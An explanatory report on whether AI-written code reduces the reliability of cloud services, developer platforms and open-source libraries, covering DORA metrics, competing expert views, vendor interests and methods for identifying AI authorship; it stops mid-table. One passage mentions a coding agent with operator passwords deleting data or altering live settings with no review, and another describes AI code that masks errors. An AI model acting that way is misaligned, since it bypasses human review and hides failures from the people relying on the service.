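# Measuring whether AI-written code makes shared software infrastructure less reliable

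## How software reliability is measured and where AI enters

Software reliability is the ability of a program or service to do its job without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions. Programs do not wear out physically, so their failures usually come from faults in the code or from conditions the developers did not foresee, such as a sudden surge of users or a full disk. AI tools now write a large part of the new code in cloud services, developer platforms and open-source libraries, and engineers disagree about whether that software fails more often as a result.

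Shared software infrastructure is software whose failure affects many organisations at once. It includes cloud services, developer platforms and open-source components. A cloud service rents out computing power, storage or databases over the internet. A developer platform stores code and runs the tools that test and release it; GitHub is the largest. An open-source component is published code that anyone may build into a product, such as a library that encrypts traffic or reads image files. A small online shop can depend on dozens of these without its owner knowing their names. The shop and its payment firm rent servers from the same cloud company, and all three run on the same open-source libraries.

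An online shop that breaks its own checkout page loses some sales. When a cloud company breaks the system that looks up network addresses in one region, the shop and thousands of other customers go down at the same time, and none of them can repair it. Faults in open-source components spread more slowly because each user chooses when to install a new version. A bad release therefore rarely stops everyone at once, but a fault can remain in some products for years after the library's maintainers have fixed it.

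### The path of a change

Suppose a cloud company's storage service waits thirty seconds for its disks to answer before it resends a request. An engineer wants to cut the wait to two seconds so that customers notice fewer delays. She can edit the file herself or give the job to a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a whole programming task. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the agent takes a description in ordinary language, generates the code, writes and runs tests, fixes bugs and prepares a proposal for the change. Many programmers use AI more lightly, accepting a few suggested lines at a time. When researchers cannot separate the tool's contribution from the programmer's, "AI-assisted" is a safer term than "AI-written".

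Either way, the edit becomes a commit, a recorded set of changes with an author and a date. The engineer or the agent pushes (uploads) the commit to the shared repository and opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge it into the main code. Automated tests run the changed software and compare the results with the expected ones. Many teams add static analysis, in which a program inspects the code without running it and warns of possible defects. A colleague then reviews the change and accepts it, asks for corrections or rejects it. In 489 popular Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tracked until November 2025, maintainers merged 7,293 of 9,428 agent-generated PRs and rejected the rest.

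The two-second wait passes its tests because the test system is never slow. It is still a defect, which is a fault in code that can make it behave wrongly, even if it has not yet done so. When the disks take three seconds to respond, the service will give up on every request after two seconds and send it again. The repeated requests will slow the disks further, until the disks do little except receive them. A defect like this, which sits in running software and causes no failure until particular conditions arise, is called a latent defect.

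Nobody can count latent defects directly, so researchers count the traces that defects leave once someone notices them. These include reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, and code churn, which is code that someone rewrites or deletes soon after writing it. Studies define "soon" differently, so a churn figure means very little without its time window. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues use bug-inducing commits, which researchers blame for a bug by working backwards from its repair. These measures are imperfect because teams also revert sound code when they change their minds about a feature, some churn is healthy tidying, and working backwards from repairs misses bugs that nobody has repaired.

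A defect that an attacker can exploit is a vulnerability, and publicly catalogued ones receive a CVE number. Vulnerabilities need to be counted separately because a service with a vulnerability can run for years without interruption.

Merged code doesn't affect customers until the company deploys it, which means installing it on the live systems, called production. Some teams deploy each PR separately and others bundle dozens together, so PRs can increase without an equal increase in deployments. An incident is an event in which the running service fails or degrades, and an outage is an incident that makes the service unavailable.

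### Measuring what happens after deployment

The usual measures for this last stage come from DORA, a research programme now housed at Google that published its first study of software teams in 2014. Harvey defines five in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. Deployment frequency and change lead time (the time from a commit to its reaching production) measure pace. Change failure rate is the share of deployments that cause a failure needing a fix or a rollback (a return to the previous version). Rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned fixes for a production problem. Failed deployment recovery time is how long the team takes to restore service after a failed deployment.

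If a team deploys 100 times in a month and has to patch or roll back 5 of those deployments immediately, its change failure rate is 5%. If it makes 8 of the 100 only to fix problems in production, its rework rate is 8%. The two rates differ partly because of cases like the two-second wait. The deployment that introduces the wait needs no immediate repair, so it counts as a success. When the storage service collapses four months later, the emergency deployment that restores the old setting counts as rework. A team that tracked only its change failure rate would miss the mistake.

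DORA added rework rate in 2024. Harvey recounts in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (2026) that change failure rate had fitted badly with the other measures since the first study, and that the researchers had come to think it was a proxy for the amount of repair work a team had to do. Stephens (2025), in *DORA 2025*, expects unplanned deployments to outnumber outright failures in most teams, which would make rework rate more sensitive than change failure rate. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *DORA metrics*, recommends rework rate as an early warning of the risks of unchecked AI-assisted development.

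The change in DORA's definition of recovery time is more directly relevant to shared infrastructure. Until 2023, DORA asked teams for their "time to restore service" whatever the cause of the interruption, so the average combined failures that began with a team's own change and failures that began with, say, a power cut at another company's data centre. The current definition covers only failures that follow a change to production. It measures a team's own work better but captures less of what the team's customers experience. When the cloud company's bad deployment takes the online shop down for an afternoon, the cloud company records one failed deployment, while the shop and the thousands of other customers who were down with it record none.

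Adding up the teams' figures would not fill the gap. Harvey advises applying the measures to one application or service at a time, and warns that combining them across teams or whole organisations can mislead, since a mobile app and a mainframe system fail in different ways and at different cost. Availability, the share of time for which a service works, is closer to what customers experience. A service with 99.9% availability is down for almost nine hours a year. DORA began asking about availability in 2018 and in 2021 widened the question to reliability, which also covers speed of response and the capacity to grow. But Harvey classes reliability as a measure of how well a team operates software, and it does not show whether a given change was good.

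### How much of the code AI writes

More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 started as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on platform activity. This figure is a minimum because GitHub can count only the agents it detects, as Rojas explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). It also refers only to first drafts, and a person may have rewritten half of such a pull request before anyone merged it. The percentage of lines that AI wrote could be higher or lower.

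The best current estimate for open source is somewhat smaller. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a tracker that samples PRs on public GitHub and checks them for marks left by agents, put the agent-marked share at 32.5% in data up to 27 September 2026. Earlier counts were far lower. AI World (2026) examined a million repositories of critical open-source software and found that agents co-authored 2% of PRs in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted commits instead of PRs and found that the AI-attributed share in the projects it scanned rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

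The estimates differ partly because they were made at different dates, and the share has been rising each month. Part of the difference is probably real, because agents seem to have been adopted later in widely used software than on GitHub as a whole, where much of the activity is in new projects that nobody else uses yet. Among repositories created during the year, those with a file of instructions for an agent averaged eight times as many commits as those without, though Rojas notes that GitHub itself describes this gap as a correlation. The counts also use different detection methods, so they can be compared only roughly.

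AI writes a much larger share of the code at the companies that build the tools. Anthropic, whose services many other organisations now rely on, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public. In it, the company reports that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, and that its average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the filing does not define a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and does not give the amount that reached production without human retouching.

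### From failures per change to failures that users feel

A simple identity connects the quality of changes with the number of incidents they cause:

incidents = number of changes × chance that a change fails

If a company made 1,000 deployments last year and 5% failed, it had 50 failures. If its engineers use coding agents this year, make 2,000 deployments and see 6% fail, it has 120. Failures per deployment have risen by 20%, while the number of failures users experience has risen by 140%. An analyst could correctly report either a slight decline in quality or a service that breaks more than twice as often. To get back to 50 failures at the new pace, the company would have to cut its failure rate to 2.5%, half the rate before its engineers used agents.

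These numbers are invented, but the combination is plausible because DORA's 2025 survey associated AI adoption with both higher throughput and more instability, as Stephens reports. Volume has clearly grown. GitHub recorded 34.3 billion commits in the year to 30 September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. It also counted 110 million agent-started PRs in September, about six times the March number. Combined with the shares of 17% and 40%, these counts imply that all new PRs rose from roughly 110 million in March to roughly 270 million in September, and that PRs without a detected agent rose from about 90 million to about 160 million. The latter increase could be because people were writing more or because many agents go undetected. It is unknown how much of this activity led to deployments of shared infrastructure.

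The harm incidents cause depends on their reach (how many users each one affects) and duration as well as their number. If the company in the example used to take an hour to recover and now takes 25 minutes, its 120 failures add up to 50 hours of trouble, the same as its 50 failures did before. One incident with wide reach can also outweigh all the others combined. If 49 incidents each interrupt service for 100 customers for half an hour, they total 2,450 customer-hours, while a fiftieth that interrupts service for 100,000 customers for two hours adds 200,000. For a cloud service or a widely used library, one or two events of that size may account for most of the year's total, and even a carefully measured average failure rate is little help in predicting them.

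The identity also covers only the incidents that a change sets off. Hardware breaks, traffic outgrows a system, and attackers find a way in through code that nobody has touched for a decade. AI can affect those incidents too, so its possible effects on reliability run along several routes:

- Individual changes can become worse or better. An agent may misjudge how a service behaves under load, as in the case of the two-second wait, or it may write the tests that a hurried engineer would have skipped.
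- Teams ship more changes, and at a constant failure rate twice the deployments bring twice the failures. The changes may also be harder to check: about 87% of agent-started PRs on GitHub alter more than one file, Rojas reports, against 79% of the others.
- An agent that holds an operator's passwords can act on live systems directly. It can delete data or alter a setting with no pull request, test or reviewer in between.
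- The flood of new code puts extra load on the platforms that store and test it, and a platform can buckle under flawless commits as easily as under bad ones. GitHub needed 4 million more processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage as monthly commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, as Tom's Hardware reported in *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*.
- AI tools can search old code for vulnerabilities much faster than people can. Whether that helps depends on who gets there first, the maintainers or an attacker, and the urgent patches that follow are themselves changes that can fail.
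- Repair can speed up. An agent that traces a collapsing storage service to a one-line edit from four months earlier shortens the outage, even if another agent wrote the line.

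## Four views of what AI-written code does to reliability

Engineers, researchers and executives disagree about which of these routes matters most. Some think AI-written changes contain more faults and that these faults are reaching users. Others think the code may be adequate but arrives faster than people can check it. Researchers who tracked agents' changes after merging report that the code is no worse than human code on what they could measure. Several people who run large platforms, or write about them, mainly blame old defects, overload and hurried repairs. Few hold only one of these views, and many work for companies with a stake in the answer.

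### AI-written changes are worse

David Loker directs AI work at CodeRabbit, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code. In CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), he argues that models learn statistically what code usually looks like, but miss the rules of a particular system that its senior engineers know. The resulting code looks right but may skip a check or run steps in the wrong order. Loker told Fortune (2026) that an AI assistant at CodeRabbit wrote code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's underlying system. He said the code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the database in production.

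Loker's team compared pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with others that did not, and counted about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI group. The team found no kind of mistake that only AI makes, so Loker's claim is about frequency. He connects it to outages because missing error checks are among the mistakes that AI makes more often. According to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*, he wants companies to keep using the tools, but to give the AI their business rules and style guides and give reviewers a checklist of its usual faults.

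William Harding, chief executive of the code-analytics company GitClear, worries more about how a codebase changes over the years. "Every time you want something, AI creates a new package for it," he says in LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026). A programmer who needs to convert currencies might look for the function a colleague wrote last year, but an AI tool writes a new one. Eventually the company has five slightly different converters, and a programmer who fixes a rounding error in one leaves it in the other four.

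Harding also objects to error masking. He argues that AI tools tend to write code that never raises an error, however unlikely the input. If the service that supplies exchange rates does not respond, a well-written currency converter stops and reports the failure. One that masks the error might carry on with a rate of zero, so that nothing crashes but customers pay the wrong amount. If Harding is right, counting crashes will miss some of the harm.

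Mark Williamson is chief technology officer of Undo, which sells debugging software. He is concerned about large, long-lived systems, which depend on years of undocumented assumptions. In *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he calls AI a "code machine gun" because it produces huge amounts of software without making anyone better at verifying or maintaining it. An engineer who receives a large part of an application in seconds may never learn what writing it would have taught her, and she will need that knowledge when the application breaks.

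Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders, and 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. This supports Williamson less than it seems to, because large companies have many incidents. If AI writes much of a company's code, some incidents will involve that code even if it is better than what people write.

### The volume exceeds what people can check

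In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Osmani (2026) argues that code review used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, but that agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it. Agents also make each review harder. An agent's reasoning usually disappears once it has produced the change, so the reviewer has to work out what the change was for before judging it.

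If reviewers can't keep up with the extra changes, reliability can fall even when AI writes code as well as people do. As an invented example, suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, 10 of them contain a defect, and reviewers catch 6, so 4 defects reach production. With agents, the team makes 200 changes of the same quality, and 20 contain a defect. If the reviewers still have time to read only 100 changes carefully and approve the rest without a careful read, they again catch 6 defects, and 14 reach production, more than three times as many as before.

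He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, observed something similar at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output of merged PRs. The load on each reviewer doubled, and automated review overtook human review. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, as it probably would have if many more serious defects had been getting through review. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that reverts miss incidents and maintenance problems, so they cannot rule out harm that emerges more slowly. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

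The automated systems that build and test code may be another bottleneck. O'Reilly cites CircleCI, which runs such systems and analyzed 28 million automated workflows. Overall throughput rose by 59%, but the median team's throughput on its main branch, the version it releases from, fell by 7%.

The DORA team, whose measures of deployment are now standard, thinks the effect depends on the organisation. Its 2025 report describes AI as an amplifier of the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of badly run ones. A team that works in small batches and can roll back quickly has some protection, while one with a fragile release process will have more changes to push through it. The analytics company DX similarly reports that quality improves at some companies that speed up and degrades at others.

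Faros AI, which also sells engineering analytics, agrees with DORA about amplification but doubts that strong engineering protects teams. Nielsen (2026), in *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026*, quotes the central claim behind what Faros calls "Acceleration Whiplash", that AI has given "a system built around human-paced development" more than it can absorb. Faros reports in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* that records from more than 4,000 teams gave no evidence that strong engineering before AI spared any of them the decline in quality. It attributes the disagreement to method, since DORA surveys people and Faros records what their systems do. That is plausible, though the two also studied different teams. DORA's findings support managers who plan to make AI safe by fixing organisational problems first, but Faros's suggest that this will not be enough.

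### AI-written code is no worse, and the predicted debt has not appeared

Technical debt is the future work that a team takes on when it cuts corners now. Harding (2024) analyzed 153 million changed lines of code and warned early that AI would increase this debt. He compared AI-generated code to the work of an "itinerant contributor" (quoted in Visual Studio Magazine, 2024) because it tends to repeat what a project already contains.

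Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for the debt in public repositories by following merged PRs from five commercial agents and from people for 90 days. No agent's PRs needed measurably more follow-up work per line than human PRs, and the agents' PRs taken together were less likely to contain suspicious security patterns. Kraishan concludes that "the feared debt has not materialized on these measures within this window". Revert rates varied by agent, with developers reverting PRs from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human PRs and PRs from Devin more often than human ones. "AI-written code" may therefore be too broad a category to call safe or unsafe.

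Kraishan offers two explanations for the good results. Agents may write conservative, template-like code, or people may give them small, well-specified jobs. The study cannot separate the two, and under the second explanation the agents would look good partly because their work was easier. The study covers PRs opened between December 2024 and July 2025, so the agents in it are now old. Ninety days is also a short time for problems from the five currency converters to appear.

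A randomised trial avoids the problem of easier work because everyone does the same task. GitHub, which sells the AI coding tool Copilot, ran one in 2024 with 202 experienced developers. They all wrote part of a web server for fictional restaurant reviews, half with Copilot and half without AI. The Copilot group was about 53% more likely to pass all ten tests. Reviewers who did not know which group had written the code also found slightly fewer errors in the Copilot group's work, but GitHub counted only readability and style faults as errors in this review. A small, new task like this is also a poor guide to the old systems that worry Williamson.

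GitHub suggests that developers who spent less time getting the code to work spent more time refining it. It adds that other studies may have found no improvement because their developers lacked the opportunity or incentive to care about quality. This explanation supports much of the worry about volume. If the benefit depends on how developers use the time they save, a manager who demands twice the output may remove it.

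### Old defects, overloaded platforms and hurried patches

Jimmy Breck-McKye, a software engineer, argues in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* (2026) that software's breakdown began about a decade before coding agents. He recalls how cloud computing let companies do without the people who ran their servers, and how free libraries let programmers import strangers' code for the hard parts. Generalists replaced specialists, he writes, and the people close to the work lost the influence they needed to raise concerns. He calls the result "a highly complex system made of low quality parts". One of his examples is PHP, the language behind much of the web, which contained serious memory bugs for more than ten years before researchers found them with AI in 2026. He uses AI heavily at work and calls it "both a cause and a symptom" of the breakdown.

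GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, emphasised rising load when he apologised for the platform's failures in April 2026. He said agents had increased activity so fast that GitHub, which had planned for ten times its capacity, was now designing for thirty times. A single pull request (a proposed code change) can involve file storage, search, permissions, notifications and several databases. When one of these slows down, the others queue and retry their requests, which slows it further. But the two incidents that prompted the apology are weak examples of this problem. One was a faulty change to GitHub's own merging tool, and the other was an overload that Fedorov thought a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) had probably caused.

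Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects hurried repairs to cause more outages because AI finds flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, according to *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026). He said banks once had a week to test a repair to a critical system, but now they must install it at once because attackers are already using the flaw. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, makes the same argument in *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months* (Silverman, 2026) and thinks the risk is greatest on older infrastructure. The reporter Dustin Volz observes in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) that companies used to save patches for weekend nights and now install them midweek. This timing also makes the failures more visible.

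Nadella blamed Microsoft's worldwide outage in November 2026 on a "latent bug", not a patch, and told another interviewer that the company should have tested more beforehand. The bug had been in Microsoft's data centres only since July, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). AI tools were already in wide use by then. Breck-McKye points out that companies like Microsoft do not disclose whether AI helped to build the systems that fail. A latent defect can therefore be AI-written, so tracing an outage to one does not rule out AI-written code as the cause.

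### Which views can be true together

Brett Goldstein, a Vanderbilt University professor and former chief information officer of Chicago, holds several of these views. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) describes companies that put off maintenance for years, then rewarded their engineers for adopting AI quickly without asking whether the new code was secure. They now face more security fixes than ever. Goldstein used to let a patch "bake in", waiting for others to discover whether it broke anything, but he thinks that wait is now too risky for anyone. In his account, AI-written code adds to the overdue maintenance, while flaws found with AI force companies to work on it in a hurry.

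The argument about volume is compatible with all the others. Kraishan, who finds no general decline in the code, also warns that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck. Williamson's complaint about engineers who don't understand what they maintain is partly about quantity. Someone can also blame past outages on old defects and still think AI-written changes are worse, because defects introduced today may cause outages in 2030. If teams that use AI also neglect their older code, as Harding believes, those defects will survive longer.

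Loker and Kraishan disagree about the quality of a single change, but perhaps less than it seems from their headlines. CodeRabbit counted issues in the PRs themselves, while Kraishan's figures on reverts and follow-up work cover only merged PRs. Both could be right if reviewers remove most of the extra faults before merging. Reliability would then depend on reviewers keeping up, and He and colleagues give reason to doubt that they will.

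### Commercial interests

CodeRabbit, GitClear, Undo and Faros all sell ways to check, measure or repair code, so they gain when customers worry about AI-written code. CodeRabbit's report ends by inviting readers to try its reviewer. Other sellers publish similar findings. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, reports in *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) that 78% of technology leaders see more incidents with AI-generated code and that 96% consider monitoring important for managing it. Qodo, which sells code-review tools, published *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*. These companies would lose business if their customers stopped using AI, so it suits them to say that AI-written code is here to stay and needs more checking.

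Sellers of coding tools have the opposite interest. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, both sell AI that writes code. Attributing outages to surging demand or impatient attackers protects those products and the two companies' reputations as operators. DORA belongs to Google, which Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* lists alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as a seller of AI for coding. The amplifier theory suits such a seller because it traces bad results to the customer's organisation. However, DORA has also repeatedly linked AI use to less stable software, which does not help Google's sales.

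The university researchers have less at stake. In the study by He and colleagues, the researchers worked mainly at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and the company they studied supplied data but took no part in the analysis. One of them, He, has since joined Microsoft. Kraishan works at Texas Tech University and has released the study's code for others to rerun. Breck-McKye wrote on his personal blog.

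Osmani warns that CodeRabbit and Faros sell into this market, but he is reassured that several companies with competing interests reached the same conclusion. Their agreement is weaker evidence than he suggests, because CodeRabbit, Faros and GitClear all profit from that conclusion. Admissions against the speaker's own interest, such as Nadella's remark about testing, deserve more weight. Harding has made others. He told LeadDev that the growth in duplication was slowing, and in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) he questions how much of the productivity of heavy AI users comes from the tools.

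### The questions in dispute

The four views part on these questions of fact:

1. Which code did AI write, and what should anyone compare it with? Loker had to infer authorship from traces in the PRs, and Kraishan could not tell whether agents received easier work.
2. Does an AI-written change contain more defects than a human change that does the same job? Loker says it does, while Kraishan finds that the answer varies by product.
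3. Does AI add security flaws faster than it helps people remove them? Loker finds more insecure code in AI-written changes and Kraishan finds less. Nadella's concern is the flaws that AI uncovers in software already running.
4. Do codebases become harder to maintain after teams adopt AI? Harding sees duplication, masked errors and neglect, none of which need cause trouble within Kraishan's 90 days.
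5. Do reviewers and tests still catch the faults as the number of changes grows? He and colleagues found much thinner human review and no rise in the revert rate.
6. Do teams that use more AI have more production failures, and do good engineering practices protect them? Faros and DORA disagree about the protection.
7. What caused the large outages of 2025 and 2026? Nadella and Breck-McKye point to weaknesses that AI exposed or aggravated, and companies rarely disclose enough for outsiders to tell whether AI also wrote the code that failed.

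## Identifying AI-written code and comparing it fairly

To find out whether AI-written changes fail more often, a researcher has to identify which changes AI wrote and then find human changes similar enough to compare them with. Mistakes in either step can hide a real difference or create a false one.

### How studies decide that AI wrote something

Most studies identify AI-written code by marks that coding agents leave in a project's history. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the usual marks. An agent may add itself as co-author in a trailer, which is a line at the end of the commit message, or less often appear as the commit's author. A program can search millions of commits for these marks, and the matches are usually right. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, checked 100 commits that their rules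 had attributed to AI and confirmed all 99 that were still available. Some matches are false because some human programmers are called Claude. Git, the software that records commits, also does not verify names, so anyone can type a co-author line, as *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out.

AI work that leaves no mark is a bigger problem. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that users can rewrite Claude Code's trailer and switch off Cursor's. Many teams also "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into one, which can erase the trailers, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project that used language models to write a computer-checkable proof of a theorem about quantum computing. AI generated all 2,778 commits,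 but only 788 (28.4%) carried an agent's mark. Early in the project, the agents had run on people's own computers and committed under those people's names.

The choice of mark also determines which agents a study covers. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found 28,154 Claude Code commits by searching for the agent's own account, and 850,157 after adding trailers and other text in commit messages. It found only 843 commits from OpenAI's Codex, although another dataset held 814,522 Codex pull requests, because teams usually squash those pull requests when merging them. A study of commits therefore covers Claude Code well but includes almost no Codex work, and the reverse is true of a study of pull requests.

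Some companies label their own AI-written PRs. The software company that He and colleagues studied had a "created-by-ai" label, but the researchers could not see how employees decided when to apply it. If employees label mainly the simple, safe changes, AI will look better than it is. The company also had logs of who used an AI tool each month and how much. These logs did not depend on anyone's judgement, but they did not show which PRs contained the AI's lines, and they left out tools that the company did not track. Of the 113 developers with no AI use in the logs, 36 had written at least one PR with the AI label.

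Other researchers look for configuration files, such as the CLAUDE.md file in which a project keeps its instructions for Claude. These files show roughly when a project adopted an agent, but not which changes the agent wrote. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found 21,078 projects with Claude configuration files, of which 63.6% also had a commit with Claude's mark. The rest may have stopped using the agent or may be using it without leaving a mark. A study will underestimate the effect of AI if it counts projects that have stopped using the agent as adopters, or projects that use it without a mark as non-adopters.

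When a commit has no marks of AI authorship, a statistical classifier can guess from its content whether AI wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues removed the marks from 7.8 million commits and trained classifiers to separate agents' work from people's. Only a third of the commits that the best classifier flagged were known agent commits, though some of the others may have been unmarked AI work. The classifiers relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of the commit message, which was typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. Among commits of similar size, they recognised Claude Code's work barely better than chance. A defect study that used such a classifier would count many large human changes as AI work. Because large changes have more room for defects, this would make AI look worse than it is.

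The remaining method is to rely on what programmers say. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched for code comments that credit an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and found 19,816 files. Hand checks confirmed the comments' claims for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 whole files. But programmers who credit an AI tool may also be the ones who check its work, which would make AI-written code look more reliable than it is. Others have reasons to play down their use. Horikawa and colleagues describe a maintainer who closed a 95-file pull request because he thought AI had probably written it. The contributor replied that he had used AI only for autocompletion, and nothing in the commits could show whether that was true.

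### What hidden AI use does to a comparison

Many studies treat every change not marked as AI-written as human-written. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), for example, sorts commits into "agent" and "non-agent" this way. The non-agent group therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code, which makes the measured difference between the groups smaller.

Suppose that human changes contain 10 defects per 100 and AI changes contain 17, so the true ratio is 1.7. If half of the "human" group is really unmarked AI work, that group will average 13.5 defects per 100. The study will compare 17 with 13.5 and report a ratio of about 1.26. More generally, if the true ratio is *r* and a share *u* of the "human" group is hidden AI work, then:

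observed ratio = *r* / (1 − *u* + *u* × *r*)

He and colleagues saw this happen in real data. When they moved the 36 mislabelled developers out of the comparison group and corrected the adoption dates of 87 others, their estimate of how much AI adoption raised a developer's output of PRs rose from 42% to 51%. The same error would also shrink an estimated difference in defects.

Dilution pulls the ratio towards 1 only if hidden AI work resembles the marked kind. It might not, because people who hide their use of AI could also be the ones who skip the checks. If marked AI changes had 10 defects per 100, the same as human changes, and hidden AI changes had 17, the "human" group would again average 13.5, and AI code would appear to be a quarter less defective than human code. So a finding that AI code is as good as human code, or better, does not by itself rule out a problem with unmarked AI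 code.

Studies can deal with hidden AI use in two ways, and both have drawbacks. Mao and colleagues took their human code from before each project's first known AI commit and matched it to the AI code by project, language, location and size. This makes hidden AI use unlikely in the human code, but it compares code from different periods. Horikawa and colleagues found that commits without AI marks have also changed over the years and now change more lines per file. Liu and colleagues used no human baseline because they judged a reliable one too hard to build, so they can report how often AI commits introduce problems but not whether people would have introduced fewer.

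### Differences other than the author

Even if every change were correctly labeled as AI or human, the two groups would differ in ways unrelated to who wrote them. Programmers choose which jobs to give an agent. In the code that Mao and colleagues studied, 62% of commits with AI code fell within the 30 days before a release, compared with 69% of human commits, so programmers may avoid AI when a mistake would do the most harm. That would make AI code look safer than it is. The kind of work also differs between pull requests and direct commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* sorted the work of one agent, Devin, by type. New features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its direct commits. Two studies of Devin could reach different conclusions just because one counted pull requests and the other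 counted commits.

AI-written and human changes also differ in size, but the direction varies between studies. At He and colleagues' company, the median AI-labelled PR changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for other PRs. Mao and colleagues found that AI commits were smaller than human ones. Comparing only changes of equal size can overcorrect for these differences. If an agent needs 66 lines for a job that a person does in 41, then a 66-line human change is probably a harder job, and the comparison favours the agent because its task was easier.

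Many studies follow only the code that maintainers merged, which leaves out the worst attempts. Suppose agents and people each submit 100 pull requests (PRs), of which 20 from agents and 10 from people are defective. Reviewers reject 15 of the defective agent PRs and 5 of the defective human ones, and merge everything else. Defects then remain in 5 of the 85 merged agent PRs (5.9%) and 5 of the 95 merged human PRs (5.3%). These rates are almost the same, although the agents' rate was twice as high before review. The merged figures measure the defects that reach users today, but not those that would reach them if reviewers rejected fewer PRs.

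Finally, the tools change faster than researchers can publish. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) was presented in April 2026, but most of the projects in it had adopted agents by July 2025. A longer study does not necessarily help. Data from He and colleagues covered three major model releases, and they tried to estimate the effect of each. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, when no new model had come out. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they concluded that they could not separate the effect of better models from everything else changing at the company.

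### Difference-in-differences

Because labels for single changes are so unreliable, some researchers compare whole projects or developers before and after they adopt AI. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Difference-in-differences is meant to remove those other effects by subtracting the change in a group that did not adopt AI over the same period.

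In a hypothetical comparison, the maintainers of 40 libraries start using a coding agent in June, and the maintainers of 40 similar libraries do not. The table gives the average number of serious bug reports per library per month.

| | Before June | After June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted an agent | 8 | 13 | +5 |
| Did not adopt | 6 | 9 | +3 |

Monthly bug reports rose by 5 among the adopters. They also rose by 3 among the others, perhaps because a new version of the programming language broke old code everywhere. The estimated effect of adoption is therefore 5 minus 3, or 2 extra reports a month. Looking only at the adopters would have given an estimate of 5, and comparing the two groups only after June would have given 4, half of which was there before anyone used an agent.

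The calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that the adopters' bug reports would also have risen by 3 without adoption. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the months before adoption. If the adopters' bug reports were already climbing faster, perhaps because the libraries were gaining users and the maintainers turned to an agent for help, researchers would wrongly attribute to the agent an increase that would have happened anyway. Agarwal and colleagues matched adopting projects with similar ones that did not adopt, and still found that in one group of adopters the code was more complex than expected two months before the first agent PR. They judged such signs too isolated to show a clear violation of the assumption, but called them concerning. The check also can't detect other changes that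 begin in the same month as adoption, such as shorter deadlines set by a new manager who also buys the AI tool.

Real projects adopt AI coding tools at different times, so researchers align them by adoption date, and the results can depend heavily on the exact method. When He and colleagues used a stricter method that compares adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted, their estimate of the rise in output fell from 42% to 14%. They argue that the stricter method understates an effect that grows with use. Any study of this kind that reports a single estimate warrants caution.

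Difference-in-differences also can't be used for projects that used AI from the beginning, because they have no "before" period to compare with. This excludes a lot of projects. Of the 28 projects using the open-source agent OpenHands whose history *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* could check, 19 had adopted it within 30 days of being created. Another limitation is that the method measures all the effects of adoption together, so the 2 extra bug reports in the example could come from worse code, more code or hastier review. This is a disadvantage for judging an AI tool but an advantage for judging reliability, because all of these effects harm users.

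### Choosing what to divide by

A count of failures means little until someone divides it by something, and the choice can reverse the finding. Here is an invented company before and after its engineers adopt agents:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed per month | 10,000 | 24,000 | +140% |
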